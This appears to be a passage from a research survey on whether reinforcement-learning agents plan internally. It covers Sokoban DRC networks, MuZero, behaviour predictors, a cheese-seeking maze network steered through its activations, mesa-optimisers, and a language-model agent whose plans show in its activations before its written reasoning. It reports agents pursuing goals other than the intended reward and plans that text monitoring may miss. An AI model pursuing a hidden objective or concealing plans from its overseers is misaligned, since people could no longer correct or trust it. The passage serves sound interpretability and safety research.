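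The DRC has no input for a goal that the board doesn't show, such as taking one particular box to one particular target. Its weights make it start routes at the targets, even when a researcher doesn't want a box there. Researchers can impose a different route by writing it into the hidden state, as Bush and colleagues did, but they then do part of the planning themselves.

New rules would be harder still. Suppose a pushed box slid until it hit something. The DRC's kernels would continue to extend routes as if each push moved the box one square, so the network might plan to stop a box on a target in the middle of an open room, and the box would slide past it. The network could plan again from the box's new position, but it would make the same mistake with the next push. Someone would have to retrain the network, because the weights that form the plan also contain the rule about pushing.

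## What inspection can and cannot establish

People may find it harder to predict what an agent will do when it plans in its activations than when it uses a separate planner, because only the separate planner leaves a record of the moves it simulated. Chung, Niekum and Krueger tested this in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) by forecasting the behaviour of four Sokoban agents, each trained for 25 million steps.

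### Forecasting the next five moves

Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly with a world model. Chung and colleagues class the third, a DRC(3,3), as planning implicitly. The fourth, which they class as not planning, is a convolutional network without memory, trained with IMPALA, a standard actor-critic method.

For each agent, they trained another neural network, the *predictor*, on up to 50,000 recorded steps. Its first task was to name the agent's next five moves, with no credit unless all five were right. For the second task, the researchers coloured a random empty square blue, and the predictor had to say whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The colour had no effect on the game. The predictor always received the board and the agent's current move, and the researchers measured how much it improved when it also received the agent's inner state:

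| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Forecasts of moves | Forecasts about the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Most-visited line of play in its search | From 40% to 87% correct | Clear gain |
| Thinker | All its imagined moves and the search summary | Similar gain | Clear gain |
| DRC | Hidden state at every tick | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Last convolutional layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

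If errors on the five moves were independent, MuZero's figures would correspond to a rise from about 83% to 97% for each move.

Chung and colleagues suggest two explanations for the moderate gains: the hidden states might contain plans, or they might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Bush and colleagues later showed that the DRC's hidden state does contain a plan, so its small gain can't be due to the lack of one. The gain may be small partly because of the plan's form. The predictor had to produce an ordered list of moves, which MuZero's search record contains, but the DRC's map leaves out the order.

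Another advantage of an explicit model is that it can be trained to predict features that don't affect the reward, such as the blue square. Training doesn't reward the DRC and IMPALA for tracking the square, but Chung and colleagues trained the world models to predict the whole board. This could matter in practice if a designer forgot to include something important in the reward.

### Running the agent in a simulator

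Researchers can also forecast an agent's behaviour without interpreting its activations. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside the DRC and IMPALA agents, let each agent play five steps inside it, and gave the simulated steps to the predictor. The resulting forecasts were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. An agent without a planner can therefore be highly predictable to anyone with an accurate simulator of its environment.

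The researchers then made the world models worse by using a much smaller model, replacing a quarter of the agent's moves with standing still, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. In an example from the small model, the agent pushed a box through a wall and the blue square disappeared.

With poor models, forecasts of moves generally lost less accuracy when they used an explicit planner's plans than when they used simulated play. A plan can still indicate the agent's next moves when some of the predicted boards are wrong, whereas a simulated agent has to respond to those boards, which may be unlike any it saw in training. Results for the blue square were mixed, probably because the poor models often failed to represent it at all.

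These tests used only one trained agent per method, and all the experiments were in Sokoban. Five moves is a short horizon in a game where a level takes about 50. Simulation shows only what the agent will probably do, not which alternatives it rejected or why.

### A search tree made of learned states

The MuZero agent in this comparison was easier to inspect than the original MuZero. Chung and colleagues gave it Thinker's world model and an extra training loss for predicting the board, so it produced a picture of the board for each imagined move. In the original design, as He and colleagues describe it, the positions in the search tree are learned hidden states, so people can read the moves, visit counts and values but can't see the boards they refer to.

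*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes a decoder, trained alongside MuZero in five games, that turns hidden states back into boards or screen images. But the decoder is also a learned network, and if it has learned what boards usually look like, it might draw a plausible board from a hidden state that has lost some of the details. The search would still be working without those details.

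MuZero searches again before every move, so even a readable line of play may change at the next move. A separate planner gives people a readable list of candidate moves, but they can understand the choice among them only as far as they can interpret the learned states and values.

### Researchers must guess what to look for

Researchers have to decide what a plan might look like before they can search for one in a learned planner. Bush and colleagues looked for plans square by square, which suits Sokoban's local moves and the DRC's board-shaped memory. This approach would help little with an agent that stores everything in one flat list or works in a setting without a map. Bush and colleagues say it remains unanswered whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

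Inspection can miss information if the researcher guesses wrong about how the agent represents it. In Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foraging agents, decoders reliably predicted an agent's future position relative to its starting point, but not relative to the agent itself. A researcher who had tried only positions relative to the agent might have concluded that its memory contained no information about its future position.

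Du and Chung saw a similar problem when they asked AI research systems to investigate a Sokoban agent. The less successful systems started by choosing unsuitable concepts to probe for, and this seems to have held back their later work on how the agent's plans form and whether those plans affect its behaviour.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reads single channels, which avoids training a probe, but somebody still has to recognise what each channel represents. This is much easier when a channel looks like a route drawn on the board, so failing to find a plan is weak evidence that there isn't one. Finding a plan is much stronger evidence that one exists, especially if interventions confirm it, but the network might still hold other plans in forms that nobody has tested.

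### A plan does not reveal the goal

Suppose every level in training had its target in the bottom right corner, as the small level from the first section does. One agent could learn to push boxes onto targets, and another could learn to push them into that corner. Both would plan to push the box right and then down, so even a perfect probe would decode the same two arrows from each. Researchers could tell the agents apart by moving the target.

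*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. An agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. It might learn to go to doors, or to anything red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to go to anything red would navigate skilfully to the wrong objects.

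Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a real network with this kind of ambiguity. It had learned from reward to find cheese, which was always in the top right-hand part of the maze during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, three distances between the cheese and other points in the maze predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it follows.

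About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. The network's preferred move where the routes separated changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

They then set a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive value, leaving the other 32,767 activations in that layer alone. The agent often walked towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they calculated

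$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where n is the number of moves on the direct path to the chosen square, and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the network gives to the correct move at step i. The result is a kind of average probability per move. In 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11.

Each number is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along a path, not a success rate. If a ten-move path scored 0.695, the agent would have only a 2.6% chance of making all ten moves without a detour or a pause. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than either intervention, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

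Mini and colleagues could also make the agent less interested in cheese. They computed

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}})$$

where h is the layer's activations during play, and the bracket is the difference between its activations for the same maze with and without cheese. With α = −1, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. With α = 1, nothing much changed, although one might expect the agent to seek cheese more strongly.

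None of these interventions required the researchers to know how the network finds its way through a maze. Steering can therefore show that a representation affects the network's behavior without explaining the algorithm that uses it. Researchers know a lot about how the DRC forms routes, but they have done less to test which goal those routes serve when the usual cues conflict.

### Is the Sokoban network a learned optimiser?

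Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for weights that earn more reward. If the trained network is also an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective, the *mesa-objective*, may differ from the reward.

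"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by how it works inside, not by what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network might solve Sokoban levels with responses that training selected, without doing any search.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post by the researchers who reverse-engineered the DRC, first called the network a mesa-optimiser, mainly because it solved more levels with extra thinking time. A commenter asked how they knew that the network used this time to search, rather than to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. The objection was fair, because a mesa-optimiser is defined by its internal structure, which behaviour alone can't establish.

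*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* has much better evidence and makes the stronger claim that it settles "in the affirmative" whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. The network learned from reward alone to extend, prune and choose between routes. Most of the routes that survive bring boxes to targets, so the procedure selects plans for a recognisable purpose.

The network's criterion for choosing routes also differs from its reward, because the path channels don't reflect the penalty for each step. The researchers used this difference to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that such a difference might arise.

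The same finding is also the best argument against the claim. Short routes usually win only because they connect sooner, so the network's bias toward them is rather like the bottle cap's ability to hold water. Training built the bias into the weights, and the network doesn't search for short routes. Even Taufeeque and colleagues, whose conference slides call the DRC a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", have not found a number that scores a whole route.

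A defender could reply that short routes are irrelevant because the objective is to get boxes onto targets. An objective doesn't have to be finely graded. In the red-door example, Hubinger and colleagues define the reward as 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The DRC has channels that mark the targets, and routes that connect to a target tend to persist. The dispute is then about whether this counts as an explicit objective or whether the weights simply make some routes stronger than others.

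The evidence does not fully support the claim under the original definition. The DRC clearly performs a form of search that it learned, but the evidence that it explicitly represents an objective is incomplete. The DRC comes closer to meeting the slides' looser definition, which is an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion.

A loose definition of a learned optimizer can include very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes its network as "technically a learned optimizer", although the network only has to find the one possible path through each maze. The post says that such a limited system isn't very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimisers.

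However, a network can pursue the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimiser. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied navigated competently but away from the cheese, and nobody has shown that it searches through plans. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. For safety, it may be more useful to test what an agent pursues in unfamiliar conditions than to settle whether it is a mesa-optimiser.

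### Language models that write out their reasoning

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes described in text. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time.

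They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another set of mazes, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent picked up that key 67% of the time. We can't tell from the moves alone whether the agent had learned to value keys or was just distracted by the key because keys usually matter in games like this.

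Reading the model's written reasoning might help, but the model's activations also contain information about its plans. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the activations before and after the model reasoned. Before the model reasoned, the activations already contained a rough map of the maze and information about several future moves. Afterwards, they contained less about the map and later moves and more about the next move. Someone who read only the text could therefore miss a plan that had begun to form before the model started writing. Researchers would need interventions like those on the DRC to find out whether the model followed that plan.
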